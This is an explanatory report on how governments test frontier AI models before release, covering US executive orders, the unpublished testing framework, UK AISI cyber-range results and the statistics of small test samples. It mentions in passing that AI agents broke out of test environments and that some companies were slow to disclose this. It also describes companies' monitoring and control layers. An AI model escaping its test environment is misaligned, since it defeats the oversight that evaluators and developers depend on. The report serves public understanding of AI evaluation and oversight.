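# What governments do when a frontier AI model fails its test, and whether cyber testing should extend to biology

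## How governments test AI models before release

A pre-deployment test is an examination of an AI model's dangerous capabilities, or of the safeguards around them, before the developer releases the model. Governments have run such tests for only a few years. In the United States the work falls mainly to CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which went by the name CAISI until autumn 2026. In the United Kingdom it falls to the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. Both rely on developers to hand over unreleased models. CAISSI's description of its own work, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks it concentrates on. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that houses the centre.)

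The models in question are frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and drafting letters. Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were frontier models in the middle of 2026. Models lose the label quickly as more capable ones come out. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026 for anyone to download, had about the same overall capabilities as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. In cyber work it was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. A testing rule that names particular models or sets a fixed level of ability may therefore be out of date within a year.

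Frontier models are hard to regulate because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. To find a flaw in software, a model reads the code, looks for places where the program mishandles input its programmers did not expect, and tries inputs until one triggers the mistake. A company can use what the model finds to repair its own product, and an attacker can use it to break into someone else's. Because most of the work is identical, a developer cannot easily remove the ability to attack while keeping the ability to defend. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens such models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses and which states control under an export agreement called the Wassenaar Arrangement.

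In biology, too, a model that can help a vaccine researcher work out why a virus will not grow in the laboratory can also help someone who wants to use the virus as a weapon. A high score in either field is therefore evidence of both usefulness and danger, and the score alone is not enough to decide whether a company should release the model.

### The five parts of a testing regime

Anyone who sets up a testing regime has to settle five things.

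1. Which models come in. A rule can select models by the computing power that went into training them, by the size of the developer, or by some measured ability. A voluntary scheme reaches only the developers who agree to join, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if a major developer declines or if the criteria are too narrow.
2. What evaluators test. They may measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, or how it behaves as an agent, that is, when it carries out a long series of steps without a person prompting each one.
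3. Where the line lies. A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a duty, a restriction or a further review begins. It may be public or, like the American cyber threshold, classified.
4. Who decides. The people who run a test need not be the people who judge its result. An evaluator may pass a score to a minister, an intelligence agency or the developer, and leave the judgement there.
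5. What follows. Suppose an evaluator reaches an adverse finding: the model, as the developer would release it, poses an unacceptable risk. The developer might then have to repair the model, delay it, offer it only to certain users or abandon it, or the government might accept the risk. A complete rule states which of these happens and who can insist on it.

Methods for testing AI agents are less settled than those for other tests. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of a recent paper on evaluating agents, says in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that earlier methods checked only the end result, such as whether an agent had correctly booked a flight. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, which only an evaluator who reads every step will notice.

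When governments arrange to test AI models before release, they most often leave out what happens if a model fails. The Commerce Department's announcement of its most recent agreements with developers, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes pre-release evaluations, research and information exchange in some detail. On results, it refers to "driving voluntary product improvements". It mentions no commitment that a developer would break by getting a bad result and improving nothing. Developers might not have joined otherwise, since a company has less reason to hand over an unreleased model if the test can stop the release. But officials must then work out how to respond to a failure when the model is finished and its launch is near.

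### The terms evaluators use

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the resources they already have, such as the internet. If novices complete a quarter of the steps in a laboratory task with a search engine, and similar novices complete half with a model, the uplift is a quarter of the task. The comparison matters because a model's answers may look alarming in a transcript even if they only repeat a textbook.

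Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training. A model that fails a hacking exercise on its first try may pass when evaluators let it run code and give it a hundred attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model seem safer than it is, because evaluators report a lower ability than a more patient user later finds.

Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from being misused, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking its users. If the model doesn't refuse a request for working attack code, for example, a filter might still block the reply.

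In a staged release, the developer gives a model to selected users first and to the public later or not at all. A power company might get a model weeks early so it can find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool. The US order on frontier models calls these early users "trusted partners".

An open model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. GLM-5.2 is an open model, so users can run it on their own machines, where its developer, Z.ai, cannot withdraw it. NIST (2026) noted in its summary of the GLM-5.2 tests that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist hostile prompts. Testing an open model after release is therefore too late to prevent anyone from obtaining it.

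Evaluators ask for a version of the model with its safeguards reduced so that they can measure what it is able to do. A model that refuses to write attack code scores zero on a hacking test even if it could have written the code. That ability still matters, because users find prompts that defeat refusals and thieves may steal the weights. NIST says that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

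A model's score without safeguards shows what the safeguards have to hold back. To find out whether they succeed, evaluators need a separate test with the safeguards on. CAISI and UK AISI reported one in July 2026, on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) quotes their conclusion that the safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development". An adverse finding concerns the model as the developer would release it, so it needs both tests. The exception is a model that will be open, for which an alarming score without safeguards is enough, because a determined user will have roughly that version.

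### The testing bodies and their powers

Four public bodies recur in this subject, and only one of them has the legal power to act on a bad result.

CAISI can tell the developer and other agencies what it found, and can publish its findings when its superiors allow it, but it cannot block a release. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government has any legal duty to listen to it. When the Commerce Department blocked two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026, CAISI appears to have tested the technology only days before. Transformer reports that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

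In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, a role in setting the classified cyber threshold. The order lets the agency's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd. It does not give the agency power to grant or refuse licences. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* quotes a clause that excludes any "mandatory governmental licensing".

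UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers. It reports flaws to developers and works with other parts of the British government, including the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published alongside GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none that CAISI did. This may suggest that UK AISI found more, but the documents show only what the two companies chose to credit publicly, and CAISI may have passed on findings that neither side disclosed.

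The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception. The AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

CAISI has a small budget and staff for its task. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. The publication Transformer puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million government loan. It reports that UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House science committee in June 2026, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law.

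The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping that job. In November the Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent leader.

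Its public reports became scarce over the same months. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a June Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put Executive Order 14409 into effect. Assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July, but both are Chinese models. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

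The testers' reporting lines may also be changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, said in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

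Critics fear that political staff could tone down or withhold findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, which is plausible because it had little of either inside the Commerce Department. The critics' worry is harder to dismiss while the reports stay private, because nobody outside the government can compare the testers' findings with the White House's decisions. Outside evaluation firms are not an adequate substitute, because the developers who hire them can limit their access or drop them.

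### From the 2023 commitments to the agreements of May 2026

The American arrangements began in 2023, when leading AI companies voluntarily promised the Biden administration that they would pursue "safe, secure, and transparent development" of their models. On 30 October of that year, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The order was the only US step up to May 2026 that placed duties on developers without their consent.

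The order also led to the US AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), which started work in February 2024. That August, the institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that set the terms for its access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to suggest ways to make the models safer, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service adds that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

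President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended its requirements. The government kept its testing body, the AI Safety Institute, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. NIST (2025) described the new centre as the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI.

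On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new administration's directives. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called them a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, as Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported. According to Transformer, the department gave no explanation.

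## What the American framework says, and what it leaves undecided

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISI announced those agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Most of it concerns defending computer systems. Section 2 gives federal agencies deadlines for strengthening their networks, and section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Only section 3 deals with testing frontier models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework for developers. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), but the framework that officials wrote under it is not public.

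### Section 3, clause by clause

Clause (a) requires officials to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The job falls to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention the department's testing centre.

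The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, the determination covers the choice of threshold, though the director presumably also decides which models are above it. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the choice of the NSA significant because it puts an intelligence agency in the lead in judging commercial products. The public gets no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually does for a federal standard, and a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies. Foreign developers may also hesitate to hand an unreleased model to an American signals-intelligence service.

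Under the voluntary framework in clause (b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered. If so, the developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, on agreed terms for confidentiality, security and intellectual property.

The 30 days in the order fall before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" means the government is one of the partners, so the sequence is government, then selected users, then the public. News reports often get this timing wrong. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, describes companies sharing new models with the government before releasing them to the public. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 May. Under the order, the government could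 have it from 30 January. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, the government's access would begin on 1 April, a month after the banks'.

The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's. A developer could release the model to the public a day after the partners received it, or never. Anthropic had chosen a long restriction for Mythos before the order. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had limited the model to a small group that included large technology companies and banks, and that it added another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order.

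Thirty days is also a maximum. The clause sets no minimum, so a developer that offered two days of access would still comply. An earlier draft, which Politico published in May, proposed 90 days. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may now be too short to reveal some risks.

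Under the last part of clause (b), the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power and banking. The order has no criteria for choosing partners and no way to settle a disagreement over the list. A place on the list could be valuable to a company, since its competitors would have to wait for the same model. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, warns that an administration could secretly admit one party's national committee before an election and leave out the other's.

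Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but section 5 expressly preserves officials' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore did not need section 3, and did not breach clause (c), when it used export controls to block two Anthropic models ten days after the signing.

The Center for American Progress nevertheless calls the block a stark contradiction of the order. It argues that the framework is now "voluntary" in name only, because any developer that saw what happened to Anthropic will hesitate to refuse a request. Developers could feel that pressure even though no licence exists. Ropes & Gray foresaw a milder version, in which a voluntary scheme becomes an expected standard once most of the industry has joined and any company that stays out has to explain why.

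### A line for review and a line for failure

The order sets only one threshold, in clause (a), which determines which models the government reviews. A regime that can fail a model needs a second threshold to determine whether the developer may release a reviewed model without changes.

Suppose the classified test consisted of 100 hacking tasks and the threshold were 40. One model solves 45 and reliably refuses such requests from ordinary users. Another solves 90, and users can get around its refusals by simply rewording their requests. The order covers both models, and both may go to the government for up to 30 days. After that, the order treats them alike, although most people would want officials to respond differently to the second.

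The government could not simply use the existing threshold to decide which models fail. The threshold measures only capability, while an adverse finding also depends on safeguards, which section 3 does not call for testing. The order also treats covered models as useful tools, and section 2 directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to them where appropriate. If a covered model were a failed model, the government would be helping hospitals get products it had judged unacceptable.

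The order also does not assign anyone to make a decision when the review ends. Officials need not write a conclusion, tell the developer what they found or finish within the 30 days, and the developer need not wait for them. If testers discovered that a model would let amateurs disable a water plant, officials could warn the company and ask it to repair the model, postpone the launch or admit fewer users, but they would need some other law to require it to do so. A company that thinks the testers made a mistake has no appeal under the order, because Section 5 rules out any right that a person could enforce against the government.

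The omission is defensible because much of the order is designed to give defenders a head start. Officials see a powerful model early, the operators of important systems get it next, and a new clearinghouse coordinates the repair of the software flaws they find. This process is useful even if nobody passes or fails a model. But it depends on defenders repairing their systems before attackers get the same capability, and the order has no instructions for what to do if they can't.

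The order does not mention biology. A model that gave substantial help with a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold, so section 3 would not apply to it. The Commerce Department's testing centre can still test for biological risks under its own agreements with developers, but the process set up by the order does not provide for using the results.

### What is known of the unpublished framework

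Officials met the 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes a White House official confirming that the framework was complete, but the White House would not discuss its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the text with selected companies.

Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings and spoke to reporters anonymously. The table lists what they told Axios and what their accounts leave open.

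| Subject | According to Axios' unnamed sources | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | The framework has no clear definition of "state of the art" or of a national security risk |
| Open models | Outside the framework, which adds that nothing in it restricts them after release | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |
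| Handling during review | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses the model | Who checks the logs |
| Reviewers | Various administration officials, with no single office in charge | Who has the last word if they disagree |
| Stage of the model | As close to public release as possible | Whether a later change to the model calls for a new review |
| Trusted partners | No clear account of who will qualify | Whether foreign governments can be partners |

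If this account is right, the framework leaves out open models, whereas the order's wording covers any AI model with enough cyber capability, open or closed. The framework may still be wider in another respect, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which the order's cyber test could not detect. None of the reports indicates whether officials read the phrase that way.

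The storage rules address a risk that the Congressional Research Service points out: a government holding sensitive details of many companies' models becomes a target for thieves. The preference for nearly finished models is harder to judge. A late version is close to what users will have, safeguards included, so testers' findings are more likely to apply to the released product. An early version would give the developer more time to fix what testers find. With a nearly finished model and 30 days, a serious flaw would probably mean delaying the launch, and the reported terms do not provide for a delay.

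Several reviewers bring more expertise but make it harder to reach a decision. An intelligence agency might want to keep a model away from the public while the Commerce Department wants an American company to sell it. If no official is named to settle the disagreement, the developer could receive conflicting answers.

The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* also reports, citing unnamed people, that officials announced the exemption for open models on 4 August. Both outlets may have relied on people from the same meetings, so the reports confirm each other less than they appear to. The exemption seems odd, because testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall. It may change little for Chinese models, since a Chinese company would be unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA. American developers of open models,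 however, might have taken part without the exemption.

The exemption may also be temporary. On 12 August WIRED reported that the White House planned to extend the framework to open models once they matched the strongest closed ones, such as Mythos and GPT-5.6. WIRED's sources expected the change within months. The Russian technology site iXBT, which relays the report in *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026), attributes it to people familiar with the discussions and a White House official. At the time, the White House had not published a revised text, a list of models or a starting date.

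The White House had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. Between then and early December, the framework does not appear to have been published, leaked in full or formally changed.

### The dispute over secrecy

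The order classifies both the cyber test and its threshold. This is understandable, because a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a hostile state could learn which abilities the NSA worries about. But the order does not classify the framework itself. Asked about this, the White House official told Axios that unclassified material was not necessarily something the government was "going to broadcast" to everyone, but gave no reason why the framework in particular should stay private.

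Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued at a conference in Las Vegas that the framework has to be flexible and encourage companies and officials to share information, whereas regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the process. That is a reasonable argument against fixing the rules in law but a weak one for hiding them, since officials could publish a flexible framework and revise it as often as they liked.

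In September more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the text. Their main complaint, as Stan (2026) describes it in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, is about competition. Large laboratories have seen the rules, but officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August previews. A small company with a strong new model must therefore plan its launch without knowing the rules its larger rivals have seen.

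The policy consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that governments may review powerful models before release and may keep their test methods secret. Her concern is the procedure around the tests. She asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer five questions about it:

1. What makes a model covered? De Mooy wants officials to publish the kinds of capability that count and the standard of evidence, so that a developer can predict a review before it finishes training.
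2. How long can a review last, and what happens when time runs out? She proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.
3. Who decides which organisations get early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong? It should, in her view, receive a written explanation, a way out of any restriction and an appeal to a different authority.
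5. What will the public learn, and when? Her minimum includes yearly figures on the models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes, together with prompt notice when a review leads to a restriction.

Her second question is the most relevant to failed tests. She would require every review to end in one of five decisions, with written reasons: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or restriction under a named legal power. Someone would then have to choose an outcome and defend it, which the order does not require. The list does not specify how dangerous a model must be for each outcome, so a government that adopted it would still have to decide what counts as failure.

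A column in the news site Semafor took a more relaxed view in August. It conceded that secrecy does not inspire confidence, since nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. But it saw little reason to suspect officials of hiding a finished safety test, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The column compared AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of accidents, research and regulation to become safe. On this view, no agency can yet certify a model as safe, and the framework's practical use is to show the government early what is coming. Some of that knowledge would be useful in American cyber operations, which is a reason to keep it private.

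The column is probably right about the state of the science, and the reported lack of definitions fits its description of the framework as unfinished. But its argument doesn't justify withholding as much as the White House does. Even a crude process affects which companies get a model first and how long a launch is delayed. Publishing the framework would do little harm if it contains as little as the column suggests. Officials could also disclose the length of reviews, the rules for choosing partners and the number of models examined without revealing any test questions.

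### The September Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September the administration added a second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name follows an executive order issued the same day that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so it does not refer to a separate class of more powerful systems. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord, but Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, did not.

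Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and after release, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. Unlike Executive Order 14409, the Accord names biosecurity and chemical threats alongside cybersecurity. It also asks companies to make sure their models do not break into systems in ways nobody intended.

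The Accord comes closer than the order to describing what happens after a bad result, because the internal team and the board committee must ensure that the company fixes any problem they find. But the company decides what counts as a problem and when it is fixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The government appoints no auditor and prescribes no test method, and the reported terms include no duty to delay a release. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the Accord as voluntary, and it is not a new law.

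Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The White House released few details. Press accounts summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* say its charter covers subjects including biosecurity and threats to finance, energy, transport and water supplies. Another subject is whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get round their safeguards. The group has 120 days to report to Trump on these risks, on standards for advanced models and on the possible harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

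Democrats in Congress criticized the initiative, and Representative Lori Trahan objected that it had no durable strategy backed by congressional authority. This matters for testing because a task force can recommend a rule about failed models but cannot give an agency the legal power to enforce it.

So far the group has mostly discussed how companies should report incidents. At its first meeting, in mid-October, it agreed to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover biosecurity. According to the White House account relayed by NDTV, members did not discuss new laws or rules. The broadcaster CNA reported that on 12 November they considered national standards for developers' incident reports and ways for operators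 of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks without legal risk. Both subjects are urgent because, over the summer, AI agents broke out of test environments and some companies took weeks or months to disclose it. But incident reports only cover what a model has already done, and pre-deployment tests are supposed to inform a decision before that happens.

The Accord's signatories met members of the task force on 3 December and agreed to deadlines for some of their promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies will also announce by then how they plan to put their internal controls in place. *EUA*, an account of the meeting in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, adds that these plans will cover biological as well as cyber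 security, and that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

The companies are due to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The task force's own recommendations on standards for advanced models may arrive a day later, so the companies may have written their minimum standards before the government says what it thinks these should contain.

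## Measuring whether a model can attack computer systems

The NSA's cyber test is classified, but UK AISI publishes enough about its own tests to show how such testing works. The simpler ones are capture-the-flag challenges. Evaluators hide a string of characters, called the flag, in a small computer system with a security flaw, and the model has to find the flaw and use it to read the string. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says the institute's suite has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, succeeded at that level 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

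A challenge of this kind tests one skill at a time, but an intruder in a company's network has to carry out dozens of linked steps on many machines. To test whether a model can do this, evaluators build a cyber range, which is a simulated network with its own servers, accounts and passwords. They give the model a starting point and a goal, then let it work alone until it succeeds or reaches its limit on tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

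Hacking is easier to measure than most dangerous abilities. A program can check whether the model obtained the flag or took control of the last machine, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. Repeating a run also costs little. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per run for one recent model on UK AISI's hardest range. The simulated network can use the same operating systems and security products as a real company, so an attack that works on the range may well work elsewhere. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons have these advantages to a much smaller degree.

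### Ten attempts at "The Last Ones"

UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company in 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking full control of it. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

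The institute then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a range focused on the computers that control industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" are too few to show that the newer version is twice as good, as its results suggest. Evaluators want to know the true success rate, the share of attempts that the model would finish if they could repeat the test forever. They usually express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, and for small samples statisticians can calculate an exact one. For a result of 3 in 10, the interval runs from 6.7% to 65.2%, and the result is compatible with any rate in between. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would finish three or more attempts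 out of ten only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65.2% would finish three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

The interval for six successes in ten attempts runs from 26% to 88%, so it overlaps widely with the interval for three in ten. Comparing the two versions directly is no more conclusive. If they were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time. Evaluators would need roughly 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in the success rate from 30% to 60%.

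The same caution applies when models tie, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. Results on "The Last Ones" cannot settle the argument, because two models that each finish 3 of 10 attempts could have true success rates of 15% and 50%.

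A government that only wants to know whether a model is dangerous can tolerate more of this uncertainty. If the model's true success rate is 7%, an attacker who can retry freely has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. At a true rate of 30%, the chance is 97%. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the owner, so the attacker may not get ten. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a success proves the model can do at least that much. Ten failures are a poor reason to clear a model, because its true rate could still be as high as 31%.

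The intervals also cover only chance variation between runs. They do not measure how the model would do on a different network, and even a thousand runs on the same range would not show that. Evaluators should still publish the intervals. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports them for ExploitBench, a benchmark of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. UK AISI has also released a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is precise enough.

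### Zero Energy, December 2026

In its newest result, announced on 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, and the model must take control of the research network. Unlike "The Last Ones", it has strong security controls and no route planted by its designers, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it.

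The table sets these results beside the earlier ones, with exact 95% intervals calculated from the number of runs.

| Range | Model | Runs solved | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
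| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The small number of runs matters much less when the results are this lopsided. GPT-6.2 Astra was also faster than its predecessor, with a median of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6. Constantin (2026) adds in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" in cyber capability.

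Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. The developer's safeguards were off, and no security team was watching the network. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers intended, though it did not give them login credentials. The runs are therefore much stronger evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can break in from outside.

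The test may also understate what models can do. UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and larger budgets, better tools or a human guide might improve on it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre noted that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, but he does not take the test as proof that a model could reliably defeat any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

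Testing models without safeguards also gives an early indication of what open models will be able to do. UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

### The length of task a model can complete

UK AISI tracks progress across many models by estimating each model's time horizon. This is how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Evaluators timed experts on over a third of the narrow tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They run each model on the whole suite and estimate its time horizon from its success rates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes.

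In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to 45 minutes at the slower rate and to about an hour and a half at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and UK AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

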